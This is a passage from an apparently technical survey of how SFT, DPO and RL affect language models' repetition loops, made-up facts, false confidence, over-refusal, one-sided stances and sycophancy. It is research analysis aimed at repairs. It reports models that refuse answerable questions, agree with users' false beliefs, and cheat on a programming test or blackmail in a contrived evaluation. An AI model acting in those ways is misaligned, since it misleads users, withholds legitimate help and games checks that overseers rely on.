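In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested open reasoning models on AIME problems. All of them looped at low temperatures, and smaller models looped more than larger ones from the same family. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, looped in 30% of its answers, while its teacher looped in 4%. The student's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

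A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra looping to errors in learning. Suppose that at some point in a proof, the teacher takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. If the student cannot distinguish the correct step from four other possible steps, it minimises its SFT loss by giving each of the five a 14% probability. Restating the fact still has a 30% probability, which makes it the student's most likely choice. Under greedy decoding, the student restates the fact, returns to the same choice and restates the fact again.

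Repetition loops also appeared in a small network trained on walks through artificial mazes. Each maze had a junction with five paths, and the training walks sometimes returned to the start. Under greedy decoding, the network often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in 5.5% of mazes, while choosing a path at random would have succeeded in 20%.

A higher temperature reduced the looping but did not fix the learning error. When the training walks also explored wrong paths, the network at temperature 1 averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

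Loops also appeared when the right choice was not hard to learn. In another version, the training walks followed one of the five paths at random. The network developed a slight preference for some paths and kept it, so its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Under greedy decoding it reached the goal in 44% of mazes. Changing the training walks to slightly favour untried paths raised this to 100% and removed the loops. SFT can therefore prevent loops if the examples show the right behaviour, at least in a task this simple.

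Real models are harder to analyse, but one case fits the explanation. The researchers cut off an answer by OpenThinker3-1.5B just before its final loop and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there with greedy decoding. QwQ-32B made progress without looping, so the prefix alone did not force the loop.

### Unlikelihood training and more SFT

Loops were a problem before reasoning models. An early remedy, unlikelihood training, lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared in the text. According to Lee and colleagues, such methods reduce repetition but often make the model worse at predicting ordinary text, because they don't train it on what to write instead. Loops became less common as models grew and instruction data improved, but returned with reasoning models, whose training examples contain a lot of checking and backtracking.

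More SFT on ordinary examples does not seem to remove repetition loops. Liquid AI's January 2026 announcement of a small reasoning model, *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, reports loops in 15.74% of answers before SFT and 14.98% afterwards. In the talk *Everything I Learned Training Frontier Small Models* (2026), Labonne, the company's head of pre-training, adds that the SFT data contained no loops. In *Jais 3* (2026), the loop rate rose during SFT in all six Arabic-centred models, from an average of 8.2% to 13.8%.

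Exposure bias would lead us to expect this, since clean examples give the model no practice at continuing its own text once it starts to repeat. But neither developer compared different SFT datasets, so the results do not show that SFT in general causes loops. Labonne also doubts that distillation from a teacher that never loops would be enough, though Liquid AI had not tested this.

### DPO on looping answers

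DPO can show the model a loop as the answer to avoid. Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, did this for a system that documents banking software. Loops had stretched jobs that normally took 28 minutes to between 40 and 160. The researchers trained the model on pairs in which the preferred answer was correct and the rejected one repeated itself:

| Task | Test cases | Loop rate before DPO | Loop rate after DPO |
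|---|---|---|---|
| Describing business rules | 30 | 13–30% | 0% |
| Listing the functions a program calls | 25 | 60% | 2% |
| Writing code for diagrams | 28 | 45% | 0% |

These are large reductions, but the tests were small. If the true loop rate were 10%, a test of 30 cases would still show no loops about 4% of the time. The 2% figure cannot come from a single run of 25 cases, because one failure in 25 is 4%.

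The researchers wrote new prompts similar to those that had caused loops and checked that the model looped on them too. Instead of using raw samples from the model as the rejected answers, they constructed answers in which a line appeared 2, 4, 8 or 16 times, copying the kinds of repetition they had seen in production. Training with 8 or 16 repeats worked best, while 2 repeats left loop rates of 5% to 8%. They did not try SFT on the preferred answers alone, so we cannot tell how much the rejected answers contributed.

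Beam search, which develops several candidate texts at once, was an alternative to training. It eliminated loops in 20 production runs when the software was set to stop as soon as it had enough complete candidates. Without that setting, 60% of runs still looped.

Liquid AI built preference pairs from real samples. For each prompt, the model wrote five answers with random sampling and one with greedy decoding, which is more likely to loop. The answer a judge model scored highest became the preferred one. If any of the six looped, a looping answer became the rejected one, whatever its score. DPO on these pairs reduced the loop rate from 14.98% to 4.32%.

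### Correcting the token where a loop begins

A DPO pair covers two whole answers, although a loop may start at one token among thousands. Final-token preference optimisation (FTPO) trains only on that token. Its developers designed it to suppress overused phrases, and Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, from July 2026, adapts it to reduce loops.

The model first generates answers at low temperature, and a program finds the loops. Each training example contains the text up to the start of the first repetition. The token that begins the repetition is the rejected one, and up to 20 other tokens that the model considered plausible at that point are the preferred ones. In the version used for Jais 3, the loss for one example is

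$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} w_c \ln\left(1 + e^{2 - \Delta_c}\right), \qquad \Delta_c = z_c - z_r$$

where $C$ is the set of preferred tokens, $z_c$ is the logit of one of them and $z_r$ is the logit of the rejected token. The weight $w_c$ is 1 while the preferred token is behind, then falls steadily to zero as its lead reaches 2. For example, if "Wait" starts the loop with a logit of 5 and "Therefore" has a logit of 4, then $\Delta_c$ is −1 and "Therefore" contributes 3.05 to the sum. Once "Therefore" leads by 1, it contributes 0.66, and once it leads by 2, it contributes nothing.

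A second part of the loss penalises changes to the logits of all other tokens, but the logits of the preferred and rejected tokens can move by up to 0.5 without penalty. This limits side effects such as the likelihood displacement seen in DPO.

The procedure has to avoid suppressing useful words. In an early version of Liquid AI's 2.6-billion-parameter model, the tokens that most often started loops included "the", "So", "Alternatively" and "Wait", all of which also appear in good reasoning. Developers therefore reduce the share of examples that reject the most common tokens. They also stop training early, when about 35% of the preferred tokens have become more likely than the rejected one. Liquid AI found that longer training tended to damage the model and often created new loops.

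FTPO cut that 2.6-billion-parameter model's loop rate from 10.2% to 1.4%, and Qwen3.5-4B's from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Both models also scored higher on benchmarks, and their best scores now came at low temperatures. Before FTPO, higher temperatures may therefore have helped these models mainly by preventing loops.

The developers of Jais 3 applied FTPO between SFT and RL, using about 11,000 examples from each model's own loops. They then tested every stage on 3,061 new prompts at temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6:

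| Parameters | Before SFT | After SFT | After FTPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 16.5% | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 9.1% | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 10.3% | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 4.0% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 5.5% | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 3.9% | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Average | 8.2% | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

This is the strongest evidence for any repair in this section, because it covers six models and compares the loop rate immediately before and after the FTPO stage. The tests used lower temperatures than the developers recommend, so ordinary users would probably have seen fewer loops even before the repair. In the 7-billion-parameter model, FTPO also raised the average score on Arabic benchmarks by about two points.

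### RL with a length limit or a repetition penalty

RL discourages loops if an answer that reaches the length limit gets no reward. For maths and programming problems, *Jais 3* gives zero reward to any answer that reaches 16,384 tokens without finishing. But a finished wrong answer also gets zero, so training makes loops less likely only when another answer sampled for the same problem is correct. Correct answers are least likely on hard problems, where loops are most common.

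With a direct penalty for repetition, a looping answer can score lower than other wrong answers. Liquid AI added one early in RL, and the loop rate fell from 4.32% after DPO to 0.36%. In Jais 3, the average loop rate fell from 1.2% to 0.6% during RL. In both cases a preference method had already removed most of the loops, so these results do not show how well RL would have worked by itself. Liquid AI notes that RL needs carefully calibrated rewards and sampling that takes a lot of compute.

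Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, compared the methods more directly, but on a different kind of loop. Their agent, based on Qwen3-8B, sometimes called a tool with the same inputs as before and got the same result. For DPO, they used the repeated call as the rejected action and the agent's next new action as the preferred one. They tested the trained agents on 300 tasks:

| Training | Tasks with a repeated call |
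|---|---|
| None | 57.3% |
| SFT on runs with the full history available | 43.7% |
| SFT on successful runs | 42.7% |
| DPO on pairs ranked by task success | 34.7% |
| GRPO with a penalty for repeated calls | 15.0% |
| DPO on repeated calls and the next new action | 6.1% |

RL worked here without an earlier preference stage, but DPO on the agent's own loops worked better. DPO also cut the average run from 15 steps to fewer than five, which gave the agent fewer chances to repeat itself. The agent still solved about as many tasks as before.

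### Why the source of the rejected answer matters

These results contradict the claim that only RL can repair a failure of generation. Preference methods can also do so when the rejected examples come from the model's own output, as the two-source account predicts. Training then lowers the probability of continuations the model actually produces, after prefixes it reaches during generation.

The squeezing effect is another reason to use the model's own loops. Lowering the probability of text that the model would hardly ever write could make the token that starts a loop even more likely, if it was already the most likely token.

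Each preference pair also has to isolate the repetition. In *DeLoop*, pairs built around a repeated call reduced repetition far more than pairs ranked by overall success did.

None of these studies replaced a model's own loops with another model's while keeping everything else the same, so the importance of the loops' source remains an inference. In the banking system, using constructed copies of the model's typical loops as rejected answers was enough to remove nearly all looping, so rejected answers need not be exact samples of the model's output.

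## Made-up facts and false confidence

A reader can spot a repetition loop at a glance, but a made-up fact looks just like a correct answer. Even when we know an answer is wrong, the text doesn't show whether the model lacked the fact or had it and wrote something else. This matters for training because a model that lacks the fact should decline or look it up, while one that has it could learn to state it.

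### Not knowing, answering wrongly and being sure

Researchers can test whether a model lacks a piece of knowledge by asking it the same question many times. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), which tests models on photographs of food, counts a dish as unknown to a model if the model doesn't rank the right name first and also fails to name the dish in ten independent attempts. This test can misjudge a model, since one with a 10% chance of naming the dish on each attempt would fail all ten 35% of the time.

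It is harder to show that a model knew the right answer but gave another. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, looked for such cases by converting each layer's activity into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When they asked Qwen3-8B in which country the Battle of Waterloo took place, it answered France with 98.9% confidence. Belgium, the correct answer, ranked second in a middle layer but only 18th just before the final one. This only suggests that the model knew the answer, because Belgium might rank highly merely because it often appears near the word "Waterloo" in texts. Mistral-7B dated the founding of the University of San Diego to 1851 instead of 1949, with 97.6% confidence, but Huang and colleagues class this as a fact the model never had.

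Confidence is a separate matter, since it was high in both cases. Huang and colleagues measure it as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities and call an answer confident at 0.95 or above. A three-token answer can count as confident with a probability of only 0.86 on its first token if the other two have a probability of 1. Confident errors are especially harmful in systems that send low-confidence answers to a person for checking, because they skip that check.

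### How SFT can teach a model to invent

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 1,000 questions about when universities were founded, and the model knows none of the dates. All 1,000 examples raise the probability of answering such a question with a year, but only one raises the probability of answering 1949 for the University of San Diego. The model can therefore learn to answer with a year well before it learns the correct dates. If a user then asks about a university outside the training set, the model is likely to make up a date, even though every training answer was true.

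SFT changes the weights most when the training tokens are improbable, so unfamiliar facts change them more than familiar ones. It also makes openings such as "I'm not sure" less likely, because none of the training answers begins that way.

Ren's finding that SFT makes answers to other training prompts more likely fits this explanation. So does the effect of SFT on Tülu 3, which Huang and colleagues tested after each stage of training on 22,267 factual questions:

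| Stage | Confident and correct | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.5% | 0.3% (63 answers) | 4% |
| After SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| After DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| After RL | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

Confident correct answers also increased at every stage, so part of the rise in confident errors comes from the model becoming more confident overall. But the last column shows that its confidence also became less reliable. Neither Ren nor Huang and colleagues compared SFT on known facts with SFT on unknown ones, so their results do not test the explanation directly. The Tülu stages also used different data, so the table cannot separate the effects of the three methods.

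### Examples of declining to answer

SFT can also teach a model to decline questions it can't answer. A developer can test the model on each question before training, keep the correct answer in the training data where the model usually gets it right, and substitute "I don't know" where it never does. The examples have to match the particular model, because training it to respond "I don't know" to questions it can answer teaches it to withhold correct answers.

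Models trained this way often refuse too much, according to *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). One likely reason is that a stock refusal is much easier to learn than the difference between familiar and unfamiliar questions. Instructions in the prompt can cause the same problem. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), small models told to refuse when the supplied documents were insufficient often refused even when the documents contained the answer. Without that instruction, a model given the wrong documents still answered 79% of the time.

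Both papers use preference optimisation to correct the balance between answering and refusing. Preference pairs can rank an answer above a refusal for some questions and below it for others.

### Invented code and the need to stop in time

Code editors use small models to fill gaps between existing lines, and these models sometimes call functions that don't exist. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) built about 100,000 training pairs from gaps in real projects. Each pair contained the developer's own code as the preferred answer and a plausible but false version, written by a stronger model, as the rejected one. The false version might differ only in the name of one method. SFT trained on the developers' code alone, while DPO and ORPO used both sides of each pair.

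The table shows how often Qwen2.5-Coder-7B exactly reproduced the developer's code in 1,950 test gaps. For the last column, the researchers cut each output to the correct number of lines before scoring it.

| Training | Full output | Output cut to the right length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.9% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 61.7% | 61.8% |
| ORPO | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| DPO | 24.2% | 25.8% |

A suggestion that runs past the gap can break the code below it, so the model has to stop where the gap ends. Every SFT example ends exactly there, which trains the model directly on when to stop. In a DPO pair, the true and false versions usually end at the same point. DPO makes stopping more likely after the true version and less likely after the false one, and since the two texts are nearly identical, these effects probably largely cancel.

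Failure to stop at the right point cannot be the main reason for DPO's collapse on this test, though Erfanian and colleagues give it as one reason. Cutting the output to the right length raised DPO's score by only 1.6 points, so most of the code was already wrong before that point. Stopping mattered more on a test with gaps of random length, where cutting the output raised DPO's score from 8.7% to 21.3%.

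Likelihood displacement is worst for near-identical pairs, and ORPO's SFT term discourages it. It may explain more of the collapse, but researchers would need to confirm this by checking whether the developers' code became less probable during DPO.

Erfanian and colleagues attribute SFT's success partly to their selection of difficult examples, but they did not filter the main training set by difficulty. The number of examples had a clearer effect. SFT on 20,000 examples scored 26.9%, well below the untrained model, while SFT on 50,000 scored 61.7%.

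DPO can still be the better method when a model only has to judge answers rather than write them. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), a model trained with DPO picked the better of two legal answers 72.7% of the time on one test and 91.7% on another, compared with 60.3% and 58.3% after SFT. These tests score the gap in probability between two given answers, which is what DPO trains.

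### How DPO can increase false confidence

Huang and colleagues also compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions, in which confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common. Chat formatting accounts for some of this. The tuned Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with its chat format and 864 with a plain question, compared with 63 for the base model. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether tuning raised or lowered accuracy, so the exact figures may be unreliable, but all the tables show a large rise in confident errors.

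Asking again seldom exposed the problem. For 68.4% of the tuned models' confident errors, repeated sampling kept producing the same wrong answer.

Huang and colleagues blame preference training in particular, because DPO's loss keeps falling however far the preferred answer is ahead. If a pair concerns a fact the model doesn't know, the model can keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain, without learning anything that would justify the certainty. Their bounded version of DPO stops pushing once the gap between the two implicit rewards reaches a ceiling $M$:

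$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\min(\hat r_w - \hat r_l,\; M)\big), \qquad M = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H / \ln |V|}$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the reference model's first token, $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $M_0$ and $\gamma$ are settings. The ceiling is lower when the reference model is less certain. With $M_0$ at 3.8, $\gamma$ at 1 and Llama 3.1's vocabulary, it is 3.8 at an entropy of zero and about 3.3 at an entropy of 1.5. At 3.3, ordinary DPO's push has shrunk to about 7% of its initial strength. The ceiling therefore removes a weak push that adds up only over long training.

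The counts of confident errors follow this pattern:

| Starting model | Passes over the pairs | Standard DPO | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 1 | 102 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after SFT | 2 | 132 | 94 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 |

Llama's rise from 102 to 132 errors came from a second pass of DPO, so it doesn't show how many errors DPO added in total. Mistral-7B-Instruct made 1,615 confident errors before DPO, and one pass of the standard version added only 15. By the tenth pass, accuracy had also fallen to 42.9% with standard DPO, compared with 47.6% with the bounded version. These results are a strong reason to avoid many passes of DPO, but weaker evidence against a single pass.

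Adjusting the ceiling to the model's uncertainty seems to matter less than having a ceiling. In a smaller test of 2,000 questions, standard DPO produced 153 confident errors, DPO with a fixed ceiling produced 142, and nine versions with adjustable ceilings produced 138 to 143.

Standard DPO caused no runaway growth in confidence in Qwen3-8B, and the ceiling did not help. Qwen3-8B started with a high first-token entropy of 1.65, but it is unclear whether the high entropy was the reason, because Llama's entropy was still 1.48 after one pass of standard DPO and its confident errors rose in the next. The proof also covers only pairs about unknown facts, whereas the training used 3,000 general preference pairs that had almost no overlap with the test questions. Any extra confidence on the test must therefore have come from training on other prompts, through the shared weights.

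The choice of winners in preference pairs may add to the problem. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) blame the preference signal, not DPO itself, for explanations that read well but do not support the right answer. In their tests, GPT-4o-mini preferred a wordy SFT model to a more concise DPO-trained one 69% of the time. They instead chose winners partly by whether an explanation logically implied the correct answer. Scores on this measure improved in 11 of 15 combinations of model and subject, but the measure had also helped select the training pairs.

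### DPO with refusals as the preferred answers

DPO can make a model more cautious if caution wins in the pairs. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three models to decline questions that an image cannot answer. They then tested them on 900 new questions, some with false premises and others about matters of opinion or things outside the picture. The models declined this often:

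| Model | Before training | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9% | 87.7% | 83.9% | 40.4% | 20.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6% | 90.3% | 87.3% | 31.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 88.7% | 38.9% |

DPO worked well on Qwen but barely changed the larger InternVL model. SFT and ORPO gave consistent results, as in the code-completion study. This may be because both train directly on the preferred answer, but the methods may also have differed in how far their settings let the models change.

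Every test question was unanswerable, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. To check for false refusals, Suresh and colleagues asked each model to describe each of the 176 images, and no trained version refused. This check was easy to pass because a request for a description is very different from the questions the models had learned to decline. Answerable questions about small details would better test whether the models had learned to look for evidence.

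In some responses, the model both declined to answer and attempted an answer. These accounted for up to 24.1% of responses from the DPO-trained Qwen and 33.2% of those from the smallest model after ORPO.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward favours guessing

If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, declining to answer receives the same reward as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right receives 0.05 on average, so guessing always has a higher expected reward than declining.

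GRPO turns this difference into training updates. If a model declines a question seven times out of eight and guesses correctly once, training makes guessing more likely. If the guess is wrong, it earns the same zero reward as declining, so nothing changes. *Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) observes that standard evaluations also tend to reward answering, so a developer who selects models by benchmark score may reinforce guessing too.

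The reward can also reinforce answers that ignore the evidence. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) warns that a model can answer a question about an image correctly from language patterns alone. If a photograph shows a yellow banana, a model that says "yellow" without using the image gets the full reward, and may give the same answer when the banana is green.

### Rewards for abstention and calibration

The simplest correction is to make a wrong answer cost more than declining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns $-c$. An answer with probability $p$ of being correct then earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average, which is positive only when

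$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and to 90% with a penalty of 9. Developers can set the penalty according to how harmful a wrong answer would be.

With this reward, GRPO can also learn from questions the model never gets right. If a group contains six wrong answers and two refusals, and the penalty is 1, each refusal gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. But the model must sometimes refuse before RL can reinforce refusal, which is a reason to include a few refusals in earlier SFT. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) applies GRPO to abstention on questions about time.

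Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. To reward it, a developer can have the model state a probability $q$ with each answer and subtract a squared error from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward} = z - (q - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a 30% chance of being correct, stating 30% costs 0.21 on average, while stating 95% costs about 0.63. The average penalty is always smallest when $q$ equals the true chance.

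Without the first $z$, a model could avoid any penalty by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero. With both terms, a model that states its confidence accurately earns an average reward of $p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Both rewards require the model to detect when it is likely to be wrong, and post-training may weaken the signals it could use. Huang and colleagues measured how well disagreement among sampled answers separated wrong answers from correct ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for instruction-tuned ones. Developers who use disagreement to choose which questions a model should decline may therefore get better results by sampling answers from the base model, as long as later training has not changed much of what the model knows.

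## Sycophancy, one-sided values and gaming of the reward

A model can know the right answer and still give it up because the user disagrees. This is a problem of disposition rather than knowledge, as is a habit of favouring one side of a moral question or of satisfying a test without doing the work. SFT, DPO and RL can all change dispositions, but with ordinary training data they do not change them equally.

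### SFT sets the stances, and common preference data barely moves them

Bhatia and colleagues used 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as abortion and immigration, to track models' stances through post-training. They sampled five answers to each question from successive checkpoints, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

SFT changed the model's stances early in training. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, its shift towards neutral answers on immigration was nearly complete after 9% of the training steps. The stances also followed the training data. About 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Neither dataset was built to teach opinions, but WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the model learned to do the same through SFT.

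The researchers then continued training with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two popular preference datasets, and most of the stances persisted. They attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed in tone, length or style. For example, if both answers about immigration are neutral and the preferred one is better organised, the pair contains no information about which side to take.

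To test this explanation, they had another model write a supportive and an opposed answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then marked one side as preferred throughout. The table shows the change in the probability of a supportive answer on immigration:

| Method | Ordinary preference pairs (UltraFeedback) | Pairs with opposite stances, support preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | +0.11 | 0.00 |
| DPO | +0.02 | +0.53 |
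| SimPO | +0.18 | +0.15 |

Only DPO behaved as the explanation predicts. PPO and SimPO moved no further on pairs with opposite stances than on ordinary ones. Ordinary pairs also had some effect, and with SimPO they raised support for climate action by 0.27. Similar stances within pairs therefore explain only part of the stability. For PPO, Bhatia and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a cause, and weakening it did allow larger shifts. PPO also has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it, so when a model is nearly always neutral, PPO has few non-neutral answers to reinforce.

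When the opposed answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards them. The arithmetic of odds alone may explain this. If training multiplies the odds of the preferred stance by ten, a stance that starts at 40% rises to 87%, while one that starts at 5% rises to only 34%. Bhatia and colleagues also report that a smaller β kept DPO closer to its starting point. The optimum derived earlier implies the reverse, but β also scales each DPO update, so the result of a short run may not match the optimum.

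Results from much larger models also point to SFT. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, which went through all of post-training, with versions that received only the SFT stage after pretraining. The two sets of models were very similar on moral dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, and cheating on a programming task. The researchers had not expected this and do not extend the claim to other model families.

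Despite this finding, these dispositions may not originate in SFT. Developers often use model-written answers as SFT examples, and if an RL-trained model wrote them, SFT may pass on dispositions that RL shaped. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* also reports that filtering out the bad examples often works surprisingly poorly. The traits studied included negative emotion, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test.

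### What happens when one side always wins

Some developers want a model to favour one side by default but still represent the other when a user asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* tested whether one-sided training preserves that ability. Its questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value such as individualism versus collectivism. For each of six values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards each side, then tested all twelve copies on new questions.

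They measured three things: which side the model chose by default, whether it could recognise the answer that matched each side, and whether it followed instructions to answer from each side. A question counted as recognised or followed only if the model succeeded for both sides. For Llama-3.1, the averages were:

| Stage | Chose the trained side by default | Recognised both sides | Followed both sides when told to |
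|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 76% | 88% |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 11% | 0.9% |
| After SFT on recognition questions | 90% | 94% | 95% |

The default and the loss of steerability both carried over to questions about work and family, which were absent from training.

DPO had similar effects on GPT-4.1 mini. The default moved almost entirely to the trained side at every penalty strength (β), but steerability stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05. A developer who looked only at the default would have missed this difference.

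RLHF on Llama-3.1 also shifted the default, which ended on the trained side for 52% of questions with the strongest KL penalty and 92% with the weakest. These percentages are less reliable because the trained models often put less than half of their probability on the two answer labels. Steerability declined during training at every penalty strength. The RLHF runs sampled no text and calculated the expected reward exactly from two fixed options, so they test the RLHF objective, not RL on a model's own writing. DPO and RLHF were run on different models, so these results can't be used to rank the two methods.

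The damage looked milder when the models wrote their own answers. A judge model scored how well each answer followed its instruction, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. After one-sided SFT, answers from models told to take the opposing side averaged 5.12, down from 6.28. The models could therefore still argue for a view that they almost never chose when picking answers from a list.

The last row of the table shows that SFT can repair this damage too. The researchers trained the one-sided models to say which of two answers expressed a given value, using examples from both sides. This restored steerability and left most of the default in place, although in one of the twelve runs the default fell to 35%. The training questions were worded much like the steering instructions, so some of the recovery may be due to the similar wording.

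A developer can also act earlier, by changing the RL objective. The paper adds a penalty when the mix of views in the model's answers departs from a chosen target $q$. If ordinary RLHF would produce the mix $p$, the new optimum is

$$p^*(s) \propto p(s)^{1-\alpha}\, q(s)^{\alpha}$$

for each view $s$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the penalty. If RLHF would split two views 99 to 1 and the target is an even split, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives about 91 to 9. The choice among answers that express the same view does not change. In a preliminary test, the method brought the mix on one value closer to its target while the reward on another value rose.

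### How RLHF amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to see in training data than a one-sided stance because the favoured answer depends on the user's views. One person may prefer an answer that supports a tax and another may prefer one that attacks it, and training on either preference rewards agreement with the user.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how a slight preference for agreement grows through the same process that turns a small majority into a near-certain answer. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user 80% of the time. If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the reward gap is about 0.2. At the RLHF optimum with $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of 7.4, so the model agrees 65% of the time.

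Shapira and colleagues prove a general rule for any behaviour under the same objective. Let $g$ be 1 for answers that show the behaviour and 0 for the rest. In the notation used earlier, the behaviour's probability changes by

$$\Pr_{\pi^*}(g = 1) - \Pr_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g = 1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than answers without it. The shift also depends on how often the starting model shows the behaviour. If it agrees with the false belief only 1% of the time, the same reward gap raises agreement to 7%. Firm knowledge before RLHF therefore gives some protection against sycophancy.

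Optimisation can reduce sycophancy even when most raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose raters favour the agreeing answer by 55 to 45 in nine comparisons out of ten, but favour the correction by 95 to 5 in the tenth. The average log-odds for agreement is then −0.11, so corrections earn a higher reward on average, and light optimisation reduces sycophancy. Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few agreeable answers with very high scores can reverse the result.

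The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each prompt. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

They then sampled several answers from a model and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. No weights changed, so the reward can cause sycophancy without any RL. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so the same biased comparisons should push it in the same direction.

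The proposed repair subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the 55 to 45 example, a penalty of 0.2 cancels the reward gap and returns agreement to 20%. This is the smallest change to the RLHF optimum that stops sycophancy from rising, but it does not reduce sycophancy below its starting level. Shapira and colleagues have not tested the repair in training. The repair needs a reliable detector of agreement, and a model may learn to endorse a belief through selective framing that the detector misses.

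### Repairing sycophancy with DPO

DPO can teach a model to correct users' mistakes instead of agreeing with them if the pairs contrast the two replies. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, built 1,000 pairs from trivia questions in which the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The preferred reply agreed if the user was right, and otherwise disagreed and gave the correct answer. The user was right in half the pairs, so the model could not lower its loss by always disagreeing.

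Sycophancy fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. As a control, Pandey trained both models on the same prompts with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled at random. Pandey compared the results with this control on an internal probe, described below, but not on the sycophancy rate, so the comparison does not show how much of the drop came from the labels, although DPO on random labels does not consistently favour correction. The tests used single questions, so the improvement may not hold when a user keeps pressing.

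The probe helps explain why so few pairs were enough. Pandey found a small set of components in the attention layers, called heads, that responded to false statements whether or not a user was asking for agreement. Switching these heads off in Gemma raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% on another set of prompts, while accuracy at judging facts barely changed. The model's internal signal marked the error even when its answer agreed with the user. A probe trained on this signal worked almost as well after the DPO repair as before, and its performance did not change with the shuffled control. DPO seems to have changed how the model used the signal. If the model had lacked the knowledge, it would have needed a different remedy, such as SFT on the facts.

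It is hard to tell from the use of DPO alone whether a model became more or less sycophantic. By Pandey's figures, sycophancy grew 3.6-fold between Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, a version that other developers had trained with DPO on general preferences.

### Why RL creates reward gaming

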